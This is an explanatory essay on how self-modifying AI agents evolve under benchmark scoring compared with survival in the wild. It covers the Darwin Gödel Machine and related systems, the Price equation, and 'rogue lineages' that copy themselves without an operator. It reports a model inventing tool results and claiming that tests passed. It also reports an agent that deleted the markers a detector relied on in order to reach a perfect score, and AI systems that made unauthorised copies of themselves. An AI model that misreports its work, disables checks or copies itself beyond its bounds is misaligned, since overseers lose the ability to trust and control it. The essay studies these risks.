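# Benchmark fitness and survival fitness in self-modifying AI agents

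## Two kinds of fitness and the parts of an evolutionary loop

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer through a surrounding program. The trained model is called the base model, and the prompts, tools and code around it are called the scaffold. Because a scaffold is text and software, an agent that can write code can also rewrite its own scaffold. Some researchers now evolve agents this way. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system in which agents rewrite their own programs and test the new versions, and later agents inherit the changes that worked.

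An agent in such a system leaves descendants because it did well on a test that people wrote. For example, if it repairs more software bugs than its rivals, the scoring harness (the program that runs each agent on the tasks, scores it and determines what happens next) makes new agents from it. By contrast, nobody scores an agent that runs on a rented server with no operator in control. It keeps running only if it keeps its server, and it reproduces by copying itself to another one.

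In both cases, a variant's fitness is how many successors it leaves relative to its rivals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the word in much the same way, for an AI system's degree of propagation. The bug-fixing agent has benchmark fitness, meaning that its score on a fixed set of tasks chosen by people determines how many successors it gets. The agent on the rented server has survival fitness, which results from lasting, copying itself and obtaining resources. An agent and all its descendants form a lineage, and a lineage that copies itself and obtains its own computing power with no operator in control is a rogue lineage. People have built systems that evolve by benchmark fitness and can study them directly. How much we can learn from them about evolution by survival fitness depends on what the two processes have in common, and on how much unnoticed work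 people do in the benchmark process.

### Lewontin's conditions, applied to software

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those respects. Because these conditions don't require genes or cells, Hendrycks can apply them to AI systems, under the names variation, differential fitness and retention.

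Variation among agents is easy to find. Two agents can share a base model and differ in a single line of a prompt, and Hendrycks expects populations of agents to differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan. Living things produce new variants through errors in copying their DNA, but computers copy files almost perfectly, so a population of agents needs some other process to introduce changes.

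Heredity, by contrast, is nearly automatic because agents can be copied perfectly. Hendrycks also counts looser forms of heredity, such as an agent designing a similar agent or imitating an earlier one, and even developers training a model from scratch with an architecture and data that worked before. Almost any AI development meets the condition if these forms count, so we learn little from knowing that it is met. Lewontin's requirement is stricter because fitness itself must be heritable. For example, an agent that stays online only because someone forgot to cancel a subscription has survived, but its copies inherit nothing that will help them survive.

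The remaining condition, differences in reproduction, is where the two kinds of fitness part. The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, makes this easy to see:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in an individual, w is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks a population average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is selection, which spreads the trait if individuals with more of it leave more successors. The second term covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring. Simple biological models often set this term to zero, but it could be large for agents that rewrite themselves on purpose.

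An invented example with 100 agents shows how the first term depends on the source of w. Fifty are "fixers", which repair many bugs but let their server rental lapse half of the time. The other 50 are "keepers", which repair few bugs and never miss a payment. If a scoring harness gives each fixer three successors and each keeper one, the next generation has 150 fixers and 50 keepers, and the fixers' share rises from a half to three quarters. If there is no harness and each agent carries on only if it still has its server, about 25 fixers and 50 keepers remain, and the fixers' share falls to a third. The agents and the equation are the same in both cases, but the covariance has changed sign.

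Benchmark fitness and survival fitness need not conflict. An agent that is good at repairing software may well be good at keeping a server running, in which case selecting for benchmark fitness would also produce survival fitness. Whether this happens is an important empirical question.

### Explicit and implicit fitness

Artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, already has terms for this difference. Adaptation is extrinsic when a program ranks individuals by a fitness function that a designer wrote, and intrinsic when there is no such function and individuals either persist or don't. Benchmark fitness is therefore extrinsic, and survival fitness is intrinsic. The physicist Norman Packard used the term "intrinsic" in the title of an early paper, "Intrinsic adaptation in a simple model for evolution", which *An Overview of Open-Ended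 Evolution* (2019) cites.

*Three Illustrations of Artificial Life's Working Hypothesis* (Bedau, 1995) describes a simple model of the intrinsic kind. Agents live on a two-dimensional grid with heaps of a resource, which reappear from time to time in random places. At each step, an agent collects whatever is on its square, then loses some of its store for being alive and some for the distance it moves. An agent dies when its store falls to zero. When its store passes a threshold, it produces a child, which receives half of the store and a copy of the parent's strategy, with occasional random mutations. The strategy is a look-up table with 1,024 entries, one for each combination of resource levels that the agent can sense on its own square and the four around it. Each entry gives one of 128 possible moves.

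The program has no code that scores how good a strategy is. Bedau and Seymour (1995), in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, call survival and reproduction in a model of this type an "implicit" function of the agents' success at finding resources and of their internal metabolism. People still shaped the outcome by choosing the taxes and the threshold, and the simulation does the copying for the agents.

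As a control, Bedau can turn up a noise setting in the model until every move is random, whatever the agent's table contains. Agents then still die and breed at different rates, and children still inherit tables, but the tables drift because they no longer affect which agents live. As with the forgotten subscription, survivors are evidence of selection for survival only if they survived because of what they inherited.

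The two kinds of fitness also differ in how stable the target is. An agent that repairs 40 of 100 benchmark bugs gets the same score whichever other agents are in the population. In Bedau's model, the worth of a strategy depends on its surroundings, which include competing strategies that are themselves evolving. The same would be true of agents that depended on the same cheap servers. A benchmark can also reward something its designers did not intend. Lo and Zhao distinguish selection towards an evaluator's target, which may be misspecified, from natural selection, which acts on realised outcomes. Survival cannot be a misspecified target because nobody specified it, though it may still be a terrible one from a human point of view.

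### Survival as an outcome

"Survival fitness" describes what happened to an agent and its copies, not what the agent wants. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and so take in the fluke. The fluke does not intend this, but flukes with this effect on ants left more descendants than flukes without it. Similarly, AI systems "need not intend to maximize their fitness" for selection to make them behave as if they did. The look-up tables in Bedau's model are an even clearer example, because a table of moves cannot want to stay alive.

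For a software agent, the trait might be quite ordinary. A scaffold might save a backup in a second location after each task because an earlier version once lost some work. If machines fail often, agents with that habit will outlast agents without it, and after enough generations most agents will have it. An observer might mistake the result for a survival instinct. But an agent that writes at length about its wish to continue and never checks the bill will disappear. Benchmark fitness works the same way. Under a scoring harness, an agent needs a high score to leave descendants, whether or not it was trying to get one.

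The evolutionary argument differs from the more familiar one about "instrumental convergence". In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes this as the view that a sufficiently intelligent system will preserve itself because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. A single agent with goals and the ability to reason could in principle arrive at self-preservation quickly. Selection doesn't require goals or reasoning, but it does require a population, heredity and enough time for other agents to fail.

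### The parts of the loop

Selection is one step in a repeated cycle, and most practical questions about agents outside anyone's control are about the other steps. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, finds three processes in every evolutionary system: generating behaviour from a genetic description, evaluating that behaviour to determine who reproduces, and reproducing the successful individuals with variation. Each process can be extrinsic, a hard-coded mechanism acting on the system from outside, or intrinsic, a mechanism within the system, so one system can combine both kinds. In Bedau's model, evaluation is intrinsic, but the programmer wrote the copying routine. An agent that edits its own code under a scoring harness at least partly reverses this arrangement, because it produces its own variation while people supply the evaluation.

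Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose checking for five properties: autonomous replication, heritable persistence of things such as prompts, memories and code, mechanisms for variation, selection pressures, and access to an environment through channels such as browsers or cloud resources. A slightly finer division helps when comparing benchmark evolution with survival in the open.

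| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Makes another running agent from an existing one | One lost machine can end the lineage |
| Inheritance | Carries the parent's prompts, tools, code and memories into the copy | Each copy starts afresh and improvements do not add up |
| Source of variation | Introduces changes that copies can pass on | All descendants stay alike, with nothing to choose between |
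| Test of viability | Weeds out variants too broken to run or to change themselves further | Broken variants use up resources and may become parents |
| Selection signal | Gives some variants more successors because of how they differ | Traits drift at random |
| Archive | Stores earlier agents, from which new parents can come | A bad turn may be impossible to undo |
| Supply of computing power | Runs the agents, their copies and any tests | The cycle stops |
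| Base model | Turns the scaffold into behaviour and writes the changes to it | The scaffold is inert text |

Even copying, which seems like the one indispensable part of an evolutionary loop, may not be strictly necessary. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection can change a population whose members never reproduce, as long as their interactions with the environment affect which variants remain. A hundred agents that never copied themselves would still become hardier on average as the fragile ones lost their machines. But their number would keep shrinking, and anything new would have to come from agents altering themselves. Self-modifying agents can do that, so they could evolve without copying, though a shrinking population makes a long lineage less likely.

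Viability and selection are easy to confuse. A viability test is a yes-or-no check, such as whether a modified agent still starts and can still edit files. The selection signal then distinguishes among the agents that pass. A harness can easily run both checks in sequence before a faulty variant does any damage. An agent that breaks its own code on its only server has no chance to run them first.

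Variation can come from chance or from design. Mutations in Bedau's model are random replacements. An agent can instead work out why it failed and write a fix, which its copies inherit. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this as a reason AI evolution could be faster than biological evolution, since AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations.

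The quality of such designs is limited by the base model that writes them. Taylor remarks that in Tierra, an early digital world of self-copying programs, it is easy to overlook the step from genetic description to behaviour, because a virtual processor performs it by executing the program's instructions. The base model plays a similar role in an agent. Current agent-evolution systems usually leave it unchanged and evolve only the scaffold, so much of what determines an agent's behaviour is never subject to selection.

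### Breeder and ecosystem settings

The terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" come from a paper on "evolvable AI" by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 and has since been disputed in print. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction in breeder scenarios, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises from open environments and human control erodes. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the better an AI is at persisting and spreading in the ecosystem case, the more successful it is.

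Benchmark evolution is a breeder setting, whereas a rogue lineage would belong to the ecosystem setting. The authors' illustration, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses benchmark indicators to represent the trait that AI breeders select for, much as a farmer might select for milk or wool. *The Brighter Side of News' Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* cites Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts by repeated variation and selection, and says that developers, benchmarks and test environments mostly control existing work of this sort.

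The definitions combine two questions, who sets the criterion of success and who controls reproduction, which can have different answers. Hendrycks describes the history of web browsers as a case of evolution in which Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft based its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Millions of users chose browsers for their own reasons, so no single body set the criterion. But no browser copied itself, and Microsoft could decide to end Internet Explorer. Commercial AI agents are in a similar position today. They may face strong market pressure, but a company can stop an agent by no longer paying for its servers. The second question, who controls reproduction and the computing power it requires, is the one that distinguishes a rogue lineage.

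Direct evidence of such a lineage would be a record of agents that persisted over several generations without an operator, bought or otherwise obtained their own computing power, and inherited differences that affected which of them lasted. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue for immediate regulation in *Reply to Boudry*, so they would have good reason to cite such a record. They instead cite narrower evidence that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in host machines. They write that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

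That is evidence for the copying part of the loop. The evidence for the other parts is indirect and comes from cases that have some parts and lack others. Agents under a scoring harness accumulate inherited improvements, but people provide their computing power. Digital organisms have evolved with nobody scoring them, but in worlds far simpler than the internet and without a language model to write their mutations. Extending these results to a rogue lineage requires assuming that parts that work separately would also work together, with no one to restart them.

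## Experiments in which agents evolve against a benchmark

Many recent experiments with self-rewriting coding agents build on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It starts with one coding agent and scores each new version on a programming benchmark. The name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Real AI systems can't produce such proofs, so the DGM makes the change and measures the result.

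The experiments used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source Python projects, and solving one may require editing several files. Polyglot contains 225 smaller exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python. Both benchmarks check the agent's code with tests that the agent cannot see.

### One round of the loop

The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a base model, a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. A round begins when the harness picks a parent from the archive. The probability pᵢ of picking agent i depends on its score and on how many working children it already has:

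sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(αᵢ − α₀)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

Here αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10 and α₀ to 0.5. A childless agent that solved half of its tasks gets a weight (s times h) of 0.5, while one that solved a fifth gets about 0.05, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine children that can still edit code, its weight also falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become parents.

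This formula determines w, the number of successors in the Price equation. Having children lowers an agent's chance of having more, so the harness doesn't keep choosing the same successful parent. An agent with a perfect score can't become a parent. Every other agent keeps some chance for the whole run, however badly it scored, because agents are never removed from the archive. Outside a laboratory, no rule would limit an agent's reproduction because it already had many children, although a shortage of servers might limit it.

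Once the harness has a parent, a model reads the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement. According to the paper's appendix, this is a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which reasoned better than the other models available at the time, although the main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs. The model is given the parent's code, the failed attempt and even the benchmark's private tests. It is told to propose one general improvement and given practical advice, such as avoiding a type of loop that can leave the agent stuck. In *Hyperagents*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this step handcrafted and fixed, and consider it a bottleneck on the DGM's ability to improve itself.

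The parent receives the proposal as if it were an ordinary software issue and edits its own code to implement it, which produces a child. The harness first tests the child on 10 tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and discards it if it can't. A child that passes is tested on 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on another 140.

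Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Entry is therefore a viability test, and selection happens later, when the harness picks parents. Zhang and colleagues state that the agents cannot change how parents are selected or how the archive is maintained.

| Part of the loop | In the DGM | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The harness sets up and runs each child | People, through the harness |
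| Inheritance | The child keeps the parent's code, apart from the edit | People, through the harness |
| Source of variation | o1 proposes a change and the parent writes it | The agents, with help from o1 and a prompt that people wrote |
| Test of viability | 10 benchmark tasks | People, through the harness |
| Selection signal | Benchmark score and number of working children | People, through the formula |
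| Archive | Stores every viable agent | People, through the harness |
| Computing power | About $22,000 for one SWE-bench run | The researchers |
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or o3-mini when scoring on Polyglot | Anthropic and OpenAI |

The agents themselves contribute only variation, and they have help even with that. An earlier program, EURISKO, generated and modified its own problem-solving rules in the early 1980s. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. During a DGM run, the harness does this work instead, using criteria that people chose in advance.

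Other systems leave even less to the evolving agents. Promptbreeder evolves prompts, which are only one part of a scaffold. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a fixed "meta-agent" writes new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones. ADAS can change much more than a prompt, but the agents it writes do not write other agents. In the DGM, the agent that solves the tasks also writes its successor, so an agent that programs better may also produce better successors. In *Hyperagents*, agents can also edit the procedure for proposing changes, but scoring is still fixed, as is parent selection in the main experiments.

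### Results with and without parts of the loop

After 80 rounds, the DGM had raised the score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%, and on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The base models were frozen, so all the improvement came from changes to the scaffold. For example, one agent swapped a tool that overwrote whole files for one that replaces a specific piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a problem and used another model to choose the best. Human engineers build similar features into coding agents, but the DGM found and kept these without a person proposing each change.

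For Polyglot, it matters which score one quotes. The harness used only 50 Polyglot tasks during evolution, and the best agent scored 38.0% on those but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). A drop like this is normal when someone picks the best of many noisy scores, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the DGM without some of them. The Polyglot figures below are for the 50 tasks used during evolution.

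| Version | Who edits the parent's code | Which agents can be parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | The parent | Almost any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | Only the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | The starting agent | Almost any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent | Only the latest agent that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

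In the version without self-improvement, which follows the approach of ADAS, the starting agent makes every edit. Its descendants can become better at solving benchmark tasks, but they never use those skills to write the next generation. Scores rose early and then levelled off, but this version still made more than half of the full DGM's gains, with 19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot. A lineage that lost the ability to get better at modifying itself could therefore still evolve, but more slowly and perhaps not as far.

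Removing the archive did much more damage. The score rose by only three points on SWE-bench and did not rise at all on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues explain that a bad edit makes later improvements harder when only the most recent agent remains. This is plausible, but their pseudocode shows that the experiment also removed selection by benchmark score. The harness still calculated scores, but each new agent replaced its parent as long as it could still edit code, even if it scored worse.

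The greedy version always branches from the best agent so far, so it selects on score and can abandon a bad edit, but never builds on a mediocre agent. It ended about ten points below the full DGM on SWE-bench and eight below on Polyglot. Keeping mediocre agents as possible parents therefore helped quite a lot, and two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. But removing both selection and the ability to return to earlier versions seems to have lowered scores far more. Outside a laboratory, the nearest equivalent to this last setup is a single agent that keeps rewriting itself in place, with no earlier versions to return to and no rivals. This evidence suggests that its edits would not improve it much unless it found its own way to compare versions.

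These comparisons rest on few runs, partly because a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap between the full system and each reduced version is several times larger than this standard deviation.

Only 51.3% of the agents that the DGM generated on SWE-bench passed the viability test, meaning they could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for the versions without self-improvement or without the archive. In the DGM, a broken child costs some money, but the parent is still there. If an agent edited its only copy and each edit had a 51.3% chance of leaving it able to edit again, it would have about a 1 in 800 chance of surviving ten edits. This is not a forecast, since newer base models would probably break their own code less often, but it gives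 an idea of how much the harness helped by keeping the parents safe.

### What a score predicts

Benchmark fitness can be evidence of survival fitness only if a high score reflects abilities that are useful elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does by moving evolved scaffolds to base models and tasks that were not used in their evolution.

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also outperformed the starting scaffold with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini improved on the starting scaffold by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 32.0% to 33.3%) and by 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (from 35.6% to 36.8%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that these improvements also generalise across models. But a gain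 of just over one point is about three tasks out of 225, and the same scaffold gained 16.5 points with o3-mini. Most of what evolved on Polyglot seems to have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved there. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench. An agent that evolved only on Python exercises also did well in other programming languages. The DGM therefore produced some general programming skill, though how much depended on the test. However, all of these tests are programming tasks, and none involves anything like keeping or paying for a server.

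The DGM's success may depend on this narrowness. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues point out that the DGM assumes the benchmark and self-modification require the same skills, which is reasonable when both are programming. If the benchmark were poetry, a better poet would not necessarily be better at rewriting its own code, and gains on the benchmark would stop leading to further gains. They report that earlier self-improving systems struggled with tasks such as reviewing papers or designing rewards for robots unless people customised them. Their own system did better on these tasks, and some of its agents developed ways of storing memories and tracking performance that also helped them produce better agents for grading mathematics. Skill at modifying agents is therefore partly separate from skill at the task, and can carry over to another field. Staying online is also a different task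 from programming, so a lineage of agents might need to evolve the two skills separately.

#### A perfect score from a broken measure

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long text to work with, it sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without using the tool. For example, it reported that software tests had passed when it had not run them. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to evolve agents that would do this less, but one of the resulting agents got a high score that was meaningless.

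The program around the model added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring code counted this as a faked tool call. On each task, an agent could get up to one point for avoiding fakes and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2, and its lineage had made real progress, for example by removing made-up tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the scoring code had nothing to detect, and the model could go on inventing results.

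The agents could not see the scoring code while they modified themselves, and gaming happened more often when the code was visible. Agent 114 may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since an edit that disabled the detector by accident would have scored just as well. People found the problem by looking at the code. In the main experiments, where o1 could see the private tests, people also searched the logs and edits for answers copied from those tests and found none.

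#### Good agents with poor descendants

A score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to which agents will found successful lineages. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that some high-scoring agents had unproductive descendants, while some with lower scores started lineages that did much better in the long run. They propose judging an agent by its "clade", a biologist's term for an ancestor and all of its descendants:

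CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all agents a′ in the clade of a

An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected score of the best member of its clade at the end of the run. The score U is the share of tasks that an agent can solve, and the expectation E is over the ways the rest of the run might go. Nobody can know CMP in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by dividing the total number of tasks that members of the clade have passed so far by the total number they have attempted.

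Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 20 and 16, while agent B passes 24 and its two children pass 30 and 33. The DGM would choose A nearly twice as often as B, because it ignores the children's scores and both agents have the same number of children. The HGM pools each agent's results with those of its children, which gives A's clade 66 out of 180 (37%) and B's clade 87 out of 180 (48%), so it favours B. It also gives more tests to agents that have done well, which moves a clade's average closer to the score of its best members.

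Wang and colleagues compared the measures used in both approaches with the long-term success of lineages. The score-based measures in the DGM and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), correlated with that success at between 0.27 and 0.44, while the HGM's measure correlated at 0.78 and 0.63. On SWE-bench Verified, the HGM also found a better agent with 2.38 times less computing time. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so these loops can break down even in a laboratory.

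This study still measures descendants' success on the same benchmark. If an agent's score only weakly predicts how well its descendants do on those tasks, I would not expect it to be a good predictor of whether they could survive without an operator.

Selection by survival would not need such an estimate, because a lineage whose members last but produce poor copies eventually dies out. Some mathematical models of selection therefore rank lineages by long-run growth.

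### How a fixed test wears out

A benchmark can guide evolution only while agents get different scores on it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) shows how quickly those scores can stop differing. The system's predecessors base each edit on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine also lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled a task that the first agent failed. In the second case, the agent tries to work out what the other did better and write its own version, rather than copying the other's code.

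The Mendel machine raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% in only 24 rounds of self-editing, using a fairly small base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The HGM reached 77.9% with the same model and budget. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Mendel machine improved from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the HGM reached 73.3%. These scores are not comparable with the DGM's because the base models differ. When Liu and colleagues moved their Polyglot scaffold to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it solved 96.9% of the full benchmark, all but about seven of the 225 tasks.

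Scores near the maximum hardly distinguish between agents. Under the DGM's formula, an agent that improves from 46% to 50% raises its selection weight by about a quarter, while one that improves from 93% to 97% raises it by less than half a percent. Selection among high-scoring agents would almost stop, even if they still differed in ways that mattered outside the benchmark.

Agents can also improve on a particular test without improving much in general. The scaffold that the HGM evolved on Polyglot had gained 27 points there. Liu and colleagues then tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, where it scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the starting scaffold. The drop is small and may be noise, but there is no sign of the earlier gain. The Mendel machine's scaffold did transfer, scoring 26.7%, so a fixed test does not always produce narrow agents.

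SWE-bench Verified also contains flawed problems. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. Engineers examined 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. This rate applies only to those difficult problems, not to the whole benchmark. In one case, the hidden tests require a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless its author happens to choose that name.

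The audit also found that answers had leaked into training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes from memory. Three of OpenAI's example problems are among the 200 on which the DGM's harness tested its strongest SWE-bench agents. This doesn't show that the DGM's scores were inflated, because its agents ran on older models. Any answers Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorised could also have helped the starting agent.

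The two faults make each other worse when agents evolve against the benchmark. Once agents can solve most of the sound problems, differences in score depend more on the flawed ones, and the easiest way to pass a flawed problem may be to recall the official answer. Repeatedly selecting the top scorers as parents might then favour scaffolds that are good at getting the base model to recall published fixes. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

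People can replace a test when it stops being useful, but the replacement may not stay useful for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and later reported that the best models' scores on its public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Another option is to let part of the evaluation evolve. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses a reviewer agent to give extra feedback on each Polyglot task, and evolves the reviewer along with the coding agent. Polyglot remains the final test.

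### Free computing power and no risk of removal

No agent in these experiments had to obtain its own computing power or avoid being removed. The DGM's agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and the Mendel machine's ran in containers with no network access. These were sensible safety measures, but they also meant that no agent could have gained an advantage from finding a server, earning money or copying itself somewhere else, so the experiments could not have selected for those abilities.

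The scores also did not include the cost of running an agent. Testing one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost the researchers about $350, or nearly $6 a task. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. One evolved improvement was to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best, which is a good strategy when attempts are free. An agent that paid its own bills would need each extra attempt to bring in more than it cost. A change to a scaffold could therefore raise benchmark fitness while lowering survival fitness.

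The harness also removed agents differently. It discarded only those that could no longer edit code, and an agent could avoid this only by passing the test of that ability. All the others stayed in the archive as stored files, which need no income and can wait dozens of rounds before becoming parents. A bad result on a task lowered an agent's chance of reproducing but did not cause its removal.

Wang and colleagues explicitly assume similar conditions in their theory: every test is repeatable, the environment resets between trials, and only the final agent's performance matters. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had a single life with no repeated trials, and any time it spent looking for improvements was time it could have spent collecting rewards. An agent that had to pay for its own server would be in much the same position.

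## What mathematical models of selection predict

Nobody knows how fast AI agents would multiply if they had to pay for their own servers. Mathematical models of selection can show what would follow from different rates and which assumptions matter most, but not what the actual rate would be. The Price equation is a good starting point because it holds for any population, whatever makes its members multiply.

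### Selection and transmission

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation in a few lines. Suppose that agents of type i make up a share qᵢ of a population and have a benchmark score of zᵢ. One generation later, their descendants make up a share qᵢ′ and score zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The type's relative fitness, wᵢ = qᵢ′ / qᵢ, is the factor by which its share has grown. The average score has therefore changed by

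Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Replacing qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ and regrouping gives

Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Shares always add up to one, so the average of w is also one. The part in brackets is then the average of w times z, minus the product of their separate averages, which is the definition of a covariance. The last sum is the average change between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. Hence

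Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

This is the earlier equation, except that w is now growth in share instead of a count of successors, so it doesn't need to be divided by its average. Gardner calls the covariance "selection" and the other term "transmission".

In an invented example, three types of agent are equally common and every copy is exact, so the transmission term is zero and only selection acts. A scoring harness copies each type in proportion to its score. Outside the harness, the types that score best grow most slowly, perhaps because they cost more to run.

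| | Growth factor under the harness | Growth factor in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scoring 20 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| Agent scoring 35 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Agent scoring 50 | 1.43 | 0.8 |
| Covariance of growth and score | +4.3 | −2.0 |
| New average score (old average 35) | 39.3 | 33.0 |

Gardner also writes the selection term as the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait. In the example, each extra benchmark point raises an agent's growth factor by about 0.029 under the harness and lowers it by 0.013 in the wild. The sign of the slope in the wild determines whether selection there preserves a skill that people bred into agents with a benchmark. Finding that sign would require measuring scores and survival in the same set of agents.

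Transmission can hide the effect of selection. Suppose that each agent in the wild also edits its successor, adding three points to its score. The average now rises from 35 to 36, even though selection still works against high scores. If scores did not affect survival, the covariance would be zero and only the edits would change the skill, which would fade if they damaged it more often than they improved it. Experiments on self-improving agents are of limited help in estimating the transmission term. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that these experiments report end-of-run gains and the effects of removing components, which don't reveal whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

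The Price equation is an identity, so it can't predict anything until we know the growth factors. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, and Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know this. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that the equation covers learning algorithms as well as natural selection, and that a performance score can stand in for fitness only if it accounts for every force that changes how common each type is. A harness that copies agents strictly by score meets this condition by design, but there is no reason to expect that the internet does.

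If we take fitness itself as the trait, we get a famous result of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes it as

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄ + the average change in fitness caused by mutation

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls if there is no mutation and each type's fitness stays fixed. In the example, the average growth factor in the wild rises from 1.00 to 1.03 while the average benchmark score drops by two points.

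### Survival of the flattest

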